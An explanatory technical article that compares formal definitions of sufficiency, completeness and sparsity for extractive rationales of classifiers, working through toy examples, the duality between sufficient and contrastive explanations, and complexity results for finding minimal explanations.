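# Sufficiency, completeness and sparsity as criteria for faithful extractive rationales

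## Formal definitions of the three criteria

An extractive rationale is a part of an input, such as a few words of a review or some pixels of a photograph, offered as the reason for the output of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The rationale is faithful if it accurately represents what the classifier used for its prediction. Researchers choose and judge rationales by three criteria: sufficiency, completeness and sparsity.

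Let $x$ be the input text, $r$ the tokens (words or pieces of words) offered as its rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the complement, which is the text left after removing those tokens. The rationale is sufficient if $r$ is enough for the prediction, complete if $x \setminus r$ is not enough, and sparse if $r$ is short. A formal definition must also specify what a rationale has to be enough for. This may be the true label of the text, the confidence of one particular classifier, the average output of that classifier when other words fill the gaps, or a guarantee that covers every possible input. Papers have used all four, often under the same names, and a rationale can pass one version while failing another.

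### Information about the true label

Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, treat the text $X$ and its correct label $Y$ as random variables. A selector, the network that chooses the rationale, gives each token a mask value $z_i$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The kept tokens form $R$ and the dropped ones form the complement $R^c$. A good rationale then meets three conditions:

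$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$$

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\;\ge\;H(Y\mid R)+h$$

$$\sum_i z_i\le s,\qquad \sum_i |z_i-z_{i-1}|\le c$$

The first line defines sufficiency, which means that a reader who saw only $R$ would give the labels the same probabilities as a reader who saw everything. The second line defines completeness, which Yu and colleagues call comprehensiveness. Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and $h$ is a margin the researcher picks. The third line defines sparsity, which they call compactness. It caps the number of kept tokens at $s$ and the number of switches between kept and dropped tokens at $c$.

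In these definitions, $Y$ is the correct label and $p$ is the true joint distribution of texts and labels, so none of the criteria refers to a classifier. Since $R$ is a function of $X$, the sufficiency condition is equivalent to $H(Y\mid R)=H(Y\mid X)$, which means the rationale must keep all the information in $X$ about $Y$. Completeness is less strict, to a degree that depends on $h$. In a balanced two-class task where the full text always determines the label, a sufficient rationale has $H(Y\mid R)=0$, and the completeness condition reduces to $H(Y\mid R^c)\ge h$. Uncertainty about a balanced binary label cannot exceed one bit, so $h=1$ requires the complement to contain no information about the label. With $h=0.5$, a complement still passes if a reader could use it to guess the label correctly 89% of the time.

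Entropy here is also an average over texts, so a selector can satisfy the completeness condition and still leave decisive evidence outside the rationale on some reviews if other reviews compensate. The condition therefore tests a selector over a population and can't establish whether the rationale for a single review is complete. Yu and colleagues added it to make rationales contain all the relevant text and to rule out selectors that signal the label by position, for example by picking the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

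### The confidence of one classifier

ERASER, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages, moved the question from the label to the classifier. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, take the class $j$ that a classifier $m$ predicts for the full text and compare its probability before and after an erasure:

$$\text{sufficiency score}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

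$$\text{completeness score}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Both scores measure a drop in the probability of the model's prediction. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the probability should drop little when the model sees only the rationale, and a high completeness score, because the probability should drop a lot when the rationale is removed.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the class *negative* a probability of 0.92 for this twenty-word restaurant review: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us all evening, though the room itself was pretty and quite warm." Three candidate rationales might then give the following results.

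| Rationale | *Negative*, rationale alone | *Negative*, complement | Sufficiency score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold", "ignored" | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "ignored us all evening" | 0.96 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| "cold" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The word "cold" alone supports much of the prediction, but removing it changes the classifier's output little because the text still describes the waiter's behaviour. The two scores rank the rationales in the first two rows in opposite orders, with "ignored us all evening" better on sufficiency but much worse on completeness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur. They trace them to an ambiguity in the rationale itself, since highlighting a phrase can mean either that the prediction depends on those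 words or that those words are enough to support it.

The negative score in the second row means that the classifier is more confident in its prediction when given only the rationale, because the mention of the pretty room counted against that prediction. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a real example from a dataset of film reviews, where the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone produce a higher probability of positive sentiment than the whole snippet does. The paper proposes reading the sufficiency score as *contextual impact*, the contribution of the words outside the rationale: zero if the context adds nothing, negative if it works against the class. This reading fits the formula because the context is the only difference between the two inputs. The paper's example uses the probability of the correct label, while DeYoung and colleagues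 use the probability of the predicted class. These differ when the classifier gets a review wrong, and only the predicted-class version concerns the decision the classifier made.

Some papers turn the sufficiency score upside down. Carton and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse the difference so that higher is better and keep the result between 0 and 1, which amounts to

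$$1-\max\bigl(0,\;m(x)_j-m(r)_j\bigr).$$

The three rationales above would score 0.98, 1.00 and 0.88. In the second case, clipping hides the fact that the context lowered the probability of the predicted class. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still uses the reversed form, applying it to classifiers of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. A sufficiency of 0.02 can therefore be very good or very bad, depending on which form a paper uses.

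Many explanation methods give every token an importance number instead of picking a set. To score these methods, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. They also average the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve. Suppose a method ranks "ignored" first in the restaurant review, then "cold", "waiter" and "soup". The review has twenty words, so these percentages select 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words, if the first is rounded up from a fifth of a word. If the classifier's probabilities on the five complements are 0.71, 0.71, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, the falls from 0.92 are 0.21, 0.21, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and their mean is 0.57.

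However, the formula in the ERASER paper starts its sum at zero and divides by one more than the number of cuts. Read literally, this adds an empty rationale to the average. For completeness, removing nothing produces no fall in the predicted probability, so the same ranking now gets 0.475. For sufficiency, the extra term compares the full text with an empty one and is the same for every ranking. The choice of version doesn't change which method scores best on a given classifier, but scores from different implementations may not be comparable.

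### The average output when other words fill the gap

Words outside the rationale can be deleted, but this leaves ungrammatical strings such as "the waiter us all evening". They can also be replaced, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by the filler used. *Baseline* sufficiency requires the predicted class to stay the same under a fixed filler, such as the mask token used to pretrain BERT-style models. *Probabilistic* sufficiency samples fillers from a distribution and requires the class to stay the same with at least a set probability. *Robust* sufficiency, the strictest kind, requires the class to stay the same for every filler within a set distance of the original input. A rationale can be sufficient with mask tokens as filler but not with real words, so a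 claim of sufficiency needs to specify the filler.

Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, build the filler into the definition. Let $S$ be the set of positions in the rationale, $S_c$ the remaining positions, and $\mathcal V$ a reference distribution from which fillers come. The average restricted prediction keeps $S$ as it is and averages the output over fillers for the rest:

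$$f_S(x)=\mathbb E_{X_{S_c}\sim\mathcal V}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{S_c})\bigr]$$

With nothing kept, this becomes $f_\emptyset$, the output of the model on an average input. For a distance $\rho$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the set $S$ is

$$\epsilon\text{-sufficient if }\ \rho\bigl(f(x),f_S(x)\bigr)\le\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\text{-necessary if }\ \rho\bigl(f_{S_c}(x),f_\emptyset(x)\bigr)\le\epsilon.$$

Both conditions require the model's output to be close to a target. Keeping only the rationale should give roughly the original prediction, and removing it should give roughly the model's baseline prediction. ERASER's completeness score has no baseline target; it rises as the probability of the original prediction falls. Bharti and colleagues add a stronger version of each property. A set is $\epsilon$-*super sufficient* if it and every larger set containing it are $\epsilon$-sufficient, and likewise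 for necessity. The stronger version is needed because adding tokens can undo sufficiency. For example, "cold" may be sufficient alone, but adding "pretty" and "warm" may change the classifier's prediction.

### Guarantees over every possible input

A separate literature, which comes from automated reasoning, allows no averages. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give the current definitions for a classifier $\kappa$ that assigns class $c$ to an input $v$. A set $S$ of features is an *abductive explanation* if

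$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } x_S=v_S:\quad \kappa(x)=c$$

and no proper subset of $S$ has this property. It is a *contrastive explanation* if

$$\text{there is an } x \text{ with } x_{S_c}=v_{S_c}:\quad \kappa(x)\neq c$$

and, again, no proper subset will do. Set the minimality clauses aside, and the second line is the denial of the first applied to the complement. $S$ is contrastive exactly when $S_c$ fails to guarantee the class. This is the weakest sense in which a complement can be "not enough": one alternative wording that flips the prediction satisfies it, however unlikely the wording.

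An abductive explanation is also called a *sufficient reason*. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college classifier that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have applied before, have good grades, or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two sufficient reasons, {passed, applied before} and {passed, work experience}, because either pair guarantees admission whatever his other features are. By the definition above, it also has two contrastive explanations, {passed} and {applied before, work experience}. He would be rejected if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither applied before nor had work experience, though lacking only one of those two would not change the decision. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature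 with every sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues use the general form of this fact, a hitting-set duality, to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

The universal condition is demanding for text. If each word can only be kept or deleted, confirming by brute force that "cold" and "ignored" guarantee the class *negative* in the restaurant review requires running the classifier on every subset of the other eighteen words, a total of 262,144 inputs. If any vocabulary word can fill each gap, the guarantee will almost certainly fail, because some combination of eighteen words of praise will outweigh the two complaints. The only sets of words that meet the condition may then be long and of little use.

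In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) describe the standard way to relax the strict definitions, which is to require a probability instead of certainty. A set is $\delta$-sufficient if the class stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features vary, and $\delta$-contrastive if the class changes with probability at least $\delta$ when the set itself varies. They write that $\delta=1$ recovers the strict definitions. This is true for sufficient reasons if every input has nonzero probability, but not for contrastive reasons, because the strict definition requires only that some values of the set change the class, which corresponds to any probability above zero. Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the sufficiency threshold as $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ has a different meaning in their work.

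### Where the definitions part

Put in one place, the four families look like this.

| What the definition concerns | Sufficient | Complete | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label, over a population of texts | $p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$ | $H(Y\mid R^c)\ge H(Y\mid R)+h$ | At most $s$ tokens and $c$ switches |
| One classifier's confidence on one text | $m(x)_j-m(r)_j$ is low | $m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$ is high | Human average length, or five cuts |
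| One classifier's average output with fillers | $f_S(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$ | $f_{S_c}(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$ | At most $\tau$ features |
| One classifier's decision on every input | No change outside $S$ alters the class | Some change inside $S$ alters the class | No proper subset will do |

The definitions in the completeness column can disagree. Removing the rationale "cold", "ignored" took the classifier's output from 0.92 to 0.12. Suppose that 30 per cent of restaurant reviews are negative, that the classifier's average output is also 0.30, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that fillers would give the same 0.12 as deletion. The ERASER score is 0.80 out of a possible 0.92, which is very high. By the definition of Bharti and colleagues, however, the output should be close to the average of 0.30, so the rationale misses its target by 0.18 and fails at a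 tolerance of 0.1. The output falls below the average because the review without its two complaints is a short notice about a pretty, warm room, which is good evidence for the opposite label. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, reading this complement reduces uncertainty about the label from 0.88 bits, the figure for an average review, to 0.53 bits. A large fall in the classifier's confidence therefore does not show that the complement carries no information about the label, and here the fall is large because the complement does carry such information.

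The ERASER scores and the label-based conditions of Yu and colleagues can also disagree because of which words the classifier relies on. If a classifier reacts only to "cold", that word alone does well on both ERASER scores, since removing it destroys the classifier's confidence. But the rest of the review still describes a waiter who ignored the guests all evening, and any reader could label the review from that, so the rationale is incomplete by Yu and colleagues' definition. The reverse happens when a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as the name of a restaurant that was common among the bad reviews in its training data. A rationale that contains every word bearing on the true label but omits the name satisfies Yu and colleagues' conditions, yet removing it barely changes the classifier's confidence. In that case the low ERASER score is more useful to an auditor, because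 the label-based conditions would approve a rationale that hides the classifier's fault.

Bharti and colleagues show when the two readings agree. With the label coded as 0 or 1, if the model outputs exactly the expected label given the input, $f(X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$, and the fillers come from the true distribution of the missing words given the remaining words, then $f_S(x)$ equals $\mathbb E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$ and $f_\emptyset$ is the base rate $\mathbb E[Y]$. Comparing the model's outputs is then the same as comparing label probabilities. Real classifiers only approximate the first assumption, and deletion and masking are not designed to satisfy the second.

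There is a further split over what an uninformative complement should do to the output. Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, who use the word "completeness" for their version, require the model to be maximally uncertain when the rationale is hidden. As a training loss they use the negative entropy of its prediction on the complement:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}=\mathbb E\bigl[-H\bigl(p(y\mid x\odot(1-r))\bigr)\bigr]$$

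Here $r$ is the mask, and the product hides the tokens that $r$ marks. With two classes, this loss is lowest when each class gets probability 0.5. Bharti and colleagues instead use the model's average output as the target, which is 0.30 in the restaurant case. The two targets coincide when the classes are balanced and the average output matches them. When the classes are unbalanced, maximum entropy is the wrong target, because someone who has learned nothing about a review should still think it more likely positive than negative, as most reviews are. A classifier that outputs 0.5 on every complement rates each one as more likely to be negative than an average review. The entropy condition of Yu and colleagues is consistent with using the base rate, because $H(Y\mid R^c)$ can never exceed $H(Y)$. For a 30–70 split, $H(Y)$ is 0.88 bits, so a margin $h$ above that is impossible to meet.

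### Length and continuity

For a single text, sparsity can be measured by counting the tokens in the rationale. Across texts of different lengths, limiting the count and limiting the proportion have very different effects. Documents in ERASER average 16 tokens in the set of sentence pairs for natural language inference and 4,761 in the set of medical trial reports. A limit of 20 per cent allows about 3 tokens in the first and about 950 in the second, which is not a short explanation. A limit of 20 tokens exceeds the length of an average sentence pair. Human annotators follow neither a fixed count nor a fixed proportion. Kamp and colleagues measured the share of tokens inside the rationale for six tasks and found 46 per cent for film-review sentiment, 19 per cent for hate speech (with normal and offensive posts as the other classes) and 1 per cent for a task about the presence of a grammatical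 phrase.

A researcher can limit the length of a rationale in several ways. A budget, such as the $s$ of Yu and colleagues or the bound $|S|\le\tau$ of Bharti and colleagues, sets a maximum length but does not reward rationales for being shorter than that. A penalty, used by Bhat and colleagues, adds the number of selected tokens to the training loss, so the final length depends on how much each token helps the prediction. The logical definitions use minimality, of which Bassan, Huang and Katz distinguish two kinds. An explanation is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is also an explanation, which by itself puts no limit on length, and *cardinally minimal* if no other explanation is shorter. Darwiche and Ji (2022) illustrate the difference in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* with an admissions classifier that rejects an applicant. Both {failed essay, failed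 interview} and {low SAT score, medium grades, failed interview} are sufficient reasons for the rejection. Neither would remain sufficient if an item were removed, so both are subset-minimal, but only the first is cardinally minimal.

Continuity is a separate requirement, though papers often bundle it with length. It is usually measured by $\sum_i|z_i-z_{i-1}|$, the number of times the mask switches on or off along the text. In the restaurant review, "cold" and "ignored" make two tokens and four switches, while "ignored us all evening" makes four tokens and two switches, so the shorter rationale is more fragmented. Bhat and colleagues add the token count and the number of switches into one penalty, which they call coherence. This weights a token and a switch equally, with no particular justification. Continuity concerns whether people can read the result. Sufficiency and completeness do not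 favour unbroken phrases, except that a classifier may respond oddly to fragments.

### Names that clash

Completeness, comprehensiveness and necessity all describe what happens to a classifier's prediction when the rationale is removed, and much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. ERASER also uses "comprehensive" for human rationales in which the annotators marked all the supporting evidence, a meaning that doesn't involve a classifier. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

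"Necessity" is a more ambiguous term. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, point out that in logic "$a$ is necessary for $b$" can mean that $b$ implies $a$, or that without $a$ there is no $b$, and that the two are equivalent. They are not equivalent in probability. Watson and colleagues use the first meaning and define the necessity of a factor as $P(\text{factor}\mid\text{outcome})$, the share of inputs with a given prediction that have the factor. They define sufficiency as $P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{factor})$, so necessity corresponds to recall and sufficiency to precision. Under this definition, the words "cold" and "ignored" have almost no necessity, since few negative reviews contain both, even though removing them from this one review flips the prediction. The erasure scores use the second meaning. Pearl's causal version, which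 Watson and colleagues also discuss, differs from both. It is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred.

The completeness axiom of attribution methods, which is unrelated to these criteria, requires the importance scores of all the features to add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. In the literature on Shapley values, which divide an output among features by a rule from game theory, the same property is called efficiency. For the restaurant review with a baseline of 0.30, the twenty scores would have to sum to 0.62. Scores with an absurd ranking could still have that sum, and the axiom does not determine whether any particular subset captures all the evidence.

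Darwiche and Hirth's *complete reason* is the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons for a decision. For Greg, it is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. No set of highlighted items can express that "either". The complete reason covers every sufficient reason that Greg's form supports, whereas a complete rationale in the erasure sense only needs to include enough of the form that erasing it leaves no sufficient reason intact, and {passed} alone is enough for that.

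The term *necessary reason* has two definitions. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used it for a decision's sufficient reason when the decision has exactly one. In 2022, Darwiche and Ji used it for the minimal clauses that the complete reason implies, and proved that these are the contrastive explanations. Greg's admission has no necessary reason under the first definition and two under the second.

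## Why a short rationale may be unable to be both sufficient and complete

In the restaurant review, a rationale of two words, "cold" and "ignored", scored well on both sufficiency and completeness. For some classifiers and texts, no rationale that short can score well on both. Toy classifiers with two or four relevant words show why.

### Redundant words and joint words

Suppose a classifier gives a class the probability 0.95 if the text contains word $a$ or word $b$, and 0.5 otherwise. On a text with both words, the rationale $\{a\}$ has a sufficiency score of 0, which is perfect. Its completeness score is also 0, the worst possible here, because $b$ keeps the output at 0.95 after $a$ is removed. Only a rationale with both words scores 0.45, the largest drop this classifier can produce. The difference in length between a sufficient rationale and a complete one grows with the number of interchangeable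 words. If any one of ten words of praise in a film review triggers the prediction, a single word is sufficient, but a complete rationale must include all ten.

If the classifier instead outputs 0.95 only when $a$ and $b$ are both present, removing $a$ lowers the output to 0.5, so $\{a\}$ is complete. It isn't sufficient, because $a$ alone also gives 0.5. If the rule required ten words together, any one of them would be a complete rationale, but a sufficient one would need all ten.

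Completeness therefore requires a longer rationale when evidence is redundant, and sufficiency requires one when evidence is joint. In both of these classifiers, though, the longer rationale contains the shorter one, so a length limit that allows the longer rationale is enough to meet both criteria.

### A text with two pairs of words

That stops being true when a text contains redundant groups of words and the words in each group affect the prediction only jointly. Suppose a text contains the words $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The classifier gives 0.95 if $a$ and $b$ are both present, or if $c$ and $d$ are both present, and 0.5 otherwise.

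| Rationale | Output, rationale alone | Output, complement | Sufficiency score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Two words are enough for either sufficiency or completeness, but no two words achieve both. If the rationale contains one whole pair, the complement contains the other. If it takes one word from each pair, it contains neither pair whole, so it is not sufficient. A third word, $c$, is therefore needed to break the other pair in the complement. Its inclusion looks odd to a reader because $c$ contributes nothing to the prediction without $d$, which is not in the rationale.

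The pattern extends to $m$ groups of $k$ words each, where any whole group triggers the prediction. A sufficient rationale needs all $k$ words of one group. A complete rationale needs one word from every group, or $m$ words. A rationale that is both needs one whole group and one word from each of the others, or $k+m-1$ words. For a review with five separate complaints of four words each, the lengths are 4, 5 and 8, so a five-word limit allows either property but not both.

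### The duality between minimal sufficient and contrastive sets

The classifiers so far are invented, but the relation between their sufficient and complete sets is general. It has been proved for strict logical definitions, in which a sufficient set guarantees the class whatever the rest of the input is, and changing a contrastive set alone can change the class. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one element with every set in the collection. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

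Suppose a sufficient set $S$ and a contrastive set $C$ had no feature in common. Some change confined to $C$ would then flip the class while every feature of $S$ kept its value, which contradicts the sufficiency of $S$. Conversely, if $S$ shares a feature with every contrastive set, then no contrastive set lies entirely outside $S$. No change outside $S$ can therefore flip the class, so $S$ is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

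In the four-word text, 0.95 counts as keeping the class and 0.5 as losing it, and each word is either present or deleted. The minimal sufficient sets are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$. Their minimal hitting sets take one word from each, which gives the four contrastive sets $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. A sufficient set and a contrastive set always overlap, but here none of these sets contains another.

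The duality can also reveal mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips everything long, and reads a short item if its thread is new or its author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {short, new} as the only minimal sufficient set, but {short, known} is another. The duality shows this because the contrastive sets are {short} and {new, known}, whose minimal hitting sets are {short, new} and {short, known}. Sufficiency and completeness don't conflict in this example, because both sufficient sets contain {short} and are therefore already contrastive.

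*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows in a corollary that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. The same words can therefore matter for both sufficiency and completeness, and the two criteria conflict only over which of those words to include in one short rationale.

### When one set can do both jobs

Rationale methods rarely use guarantees over every input. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* gives the closest result for the average output with fillers. Bharti and colleagues compare that output with $f(x)$ for sufficiency and with the baseline $f_\emptyset(x)$ for necessity. Their "super" version of each criterion must also hold for every superset.

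Their lemma concerns an $\epsilon$-sufficient set and an $\epsilon$-necessary set, where $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$. If the sufficient set is super sufficient, or the necessary set is super necessary, the two sets must share a feature. Suppose the sufficient set is super sufficient and they share none. The complement of the necessary set then contains the sufficient set, so by super sufficiency the complement's output is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. By necessity, that output is also within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset(x)$. The triangle inequality puts $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$ at most $2\epsilon$ apart, which contradicts the choice of $\epsilon$.

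Their theorem assumes both strong properties at once. Given a super sufficient set of size $\tau_1$ and a super necessary set of size $\tau_2$, the union is both sufficient and necessary, and because of the overlap its size satisfies

$$\max(\tau_1,\tau_2)\;\le\;|S^*|\;<\;\tau_1+\tau_2.$$

If one set contains the other, the larger one does both jobs alone.

The four-word text meets the conditions if deletion is used as the filler. The outputs $f(x)=0.95$ and $f_\emptyset(x)=0.5$ are 0.45 apart, so the tolerance can be anything under 0.225. The set $\{a,b\}$ is super sufficient because adding $c$ or $d$ leaves the output at 0.95, and $\{a,c\}$ is super necessary because removing more words leaves it at 0.5. They share $a$, and their union $\{a,b,c\}$ has three words, which is between the bounds of two and four. No pair is both sufficient and complete, even though the lower bound allows one,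 so the theorem doesn't settle whether a given budget is enough. The lower bound applies to other rationales only if the two starting sets are the shortest super sufficient and super necessary sets.

The theorem depends heavily on the "super" assumptions. Take the sentence "The food was good and the service was not bad", and a classifier that gives *positive* 0.95 for the whole sentence, for "good" alone and for "not bad" alone, but 0.5 for any other subset of "good", "not" and "bad". Then {good} is sufficient, and {not} is complete because removing it leaves "good" and "bad". These are one-word sets with no overlap. If the theorem applied, a single word would be both sufficient and complete, but here only all three words together are. The assumption fails because "good" is no longer sufficient once "bad" is added.

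This also happens in trained networks. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that was enough for ResNet50, a standard image network, to output "ladybug". Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the output to "adolescent newt". With the whole photograph, the output was "ladybug" again.

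In another of their cases, the size of the rationale depends heavily on whether it must preserve the class or the confidence. ResNet50 classified a photograph as a washbasin with confidence 0.6. A very small set of pixels kept that class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. That drop of 0.56 would be a poor sufficiency score. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary for the class, and gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole image did. A set that met both conditions and also matched the original confidence of 0.6 had to include 82 per cent of the image.

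### Classifiers without a conflict

Sufficiency and completeness do not conflict if a classifier's output is a sum of separate contributions from the words. The sufficiency score is then the total contribution of the words outside the rationale, and the completeness score is the total contribution of the words inside it. The two scores add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on an empty one. For a rationale of fixed length, the words with the largest contributions therefore give the best value of both scores. In the four-word text, the difference is 0.45, but the scores add up to 0 for $\{a,b\}$ and to 0.9 for $\{a,c\}$. A sum below the difference indicates redundant evidence, and a sum above it indicates joint evidence.

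Something similar holds for a linear classifier, which compares a sum of weights with a threshold. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) rank the features of an input by how strongly each supports the current class. The shortest sufficient set and the smallest set of features whose change flips the class both come from the top of this ranking. One set therefore contains the other, and the longer one is sufficient and includes features whose change flips the class.

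The "or" and "and" classifiers are of this kind, with thresholds of one word and two words. The four-word classifier cannot be, because its weights would have to contradict each other. If $a$ and $b$ together reach the threshold, and $c$ and $d$ do too, the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But $a$ and $c$ together fall short of it, and so do $b$ and $d$, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold. This type of conflict can arise only when words interact.

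### Moving the weight between the two criteria

For cases where a budget doesn't allow both, Bharti and colleagues mix the two distances with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and look for the set of at most $\tau$ features that minimises

$$\alpha\,\rho\bigl(f(x),f_S(x)\bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\rho\bigl(f_{S_c}(x),f_\emptyset(x)\bigr).$$

Only sufficiency counts at $\alpha=1$, and only necessity counts at $\alpha=0$. If the minimum value is $\epsilon$, the chosen set is sufficient to within $\epsilon/\alpha$ and necessary to within $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

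With a budget of two words in the four-word text, $\{a,b\}$ has a loss of $0.45(1-\alpha)$ and $\{a,c\}$ has a loss of $0.45\alpha$. The best choice is a necessary pair ($\{a,c\}$) when $\alpha<0.5$ and a sufficient pair ($\{a,b\}$) when $\alpha>0.5$, with no compromise in between. At $\alpha=0.5$ both losses are 0.225, which guarantees only that each property holds to within 0.45, the whole range of the classifier. With a budget of three, $\{a,b,c\}$ has zero loss at any $\alpha$. Averaging the criteria therefore hides a conflict unless someone looks at the two terms separately.

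Bharti and colleagues measured how much the best set changes as $\alpha$ rises from 0 by counting the features on which it differs from the purely necessary set. They used 100 inputs for each of two ten-feature models, a linear regression on synthetic data and a random forest that predicts whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. With three features allowed, the best set changed steadily in both models. With six, most of the change came as soon as sufficiency had any weight. With nine, the linear model's best set stayed nearly the same until $\alpha$ passed 0.8 and then changed sharply, while the forest's changed much as it had with three.

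The drift in the linear model is surprising at first, because a linear model should have no conflict. Write $\beta_i$ for the weight of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its mean. If the fillers are independent of the features kept, both distances equal

$$\Bigl|\sum_{i\notin S}\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)\Bigr|,$$

and $\alpha$ makes no difference. But the synthetic features were correlated, and the fillers came from the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones. When a removed feature has a close relative in the complement, such a filler largely restores it. Redundancy can thus come from the data and the choice of filler, even when the model treats each feature separately.

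The same happened with photographs of faces. Bharti and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles and found that the mouth was sufficient. It wasn't necessary, because when they removed the mouth and had a generative model fill it in from the rest of the face, the model kept generating a smile. The masks they optimised for necessity also included the dimples and the eyes, and when these were removed along with the mouth, half of the generated faces had no smile. If the mouth had been covered with a grey patch instead, the network would have had no generated smile to detect, and the mouth alone might have seemed necessary.

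Brain scans can contain redundant evidence because a patient may have several bleeds. On 20 scans that a network had classified as showing a haemorrhage, the sufficient masks covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, whereas the necessary masks covered at least part of every bleed. In one scan with bleeds in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left, so a doctor who took it for a list of findings would miss the bleed on the right. Masks optimised jointly for both criteria were nearly identical to the necessary ones, as the theorem predicts when the sufficient set lies inside the necessary set. However, "necessary" has a limited meaning here, because removing the necessary region returned the network's output to about 0.64, its value on the average scan, and did not make the network classify the brain as healthy.

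Another option is to give more than one rationale. Watson and colleagues measure necessity as the share of inputs with a given prediction that contain the stated factors, and they compute it for the whole list of minimal sufficient factors. Suppose each of the four words appears independently in half of all texts. Then seven texts in sixteen get the output 0.95, and $\{a,b\}$ covers four of those seven. Listing "$a$ and $b$" and "$c$ and $d$" as alternatives covers all seven, and it shows that either pair is enough, which $\{a,b,c\}$ does not. Watson and colleagues note that a trade-off remains, because a stricter threshold for sufficiency excludes more factors, so the list covers fewer cases.

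### Finding the shortest set

Even without a conflict, the shortest sufficient set can be very hard to find. Barceló and colleagues classify the difficulty for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features, under the strict definition of sufficiency:

| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the shortest sufficient set | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
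| Find the fewest changes that flip the class | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this for every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ would probably remain difficult even if NP problems could be solved instantly. For networks, completeness in its weakest sense is easier than sufficiency because one altered input is enough to prove that the class can flip, whereas a set is sufficient only if the class stays the same for every input that agrees with it.

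The duality allows the shortest sufficient set to be found indirectly, by collecting contrastive examples and computing their smallest hitting set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often faster than searching for the set directly. The hitting-set problem is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers can often handle it.

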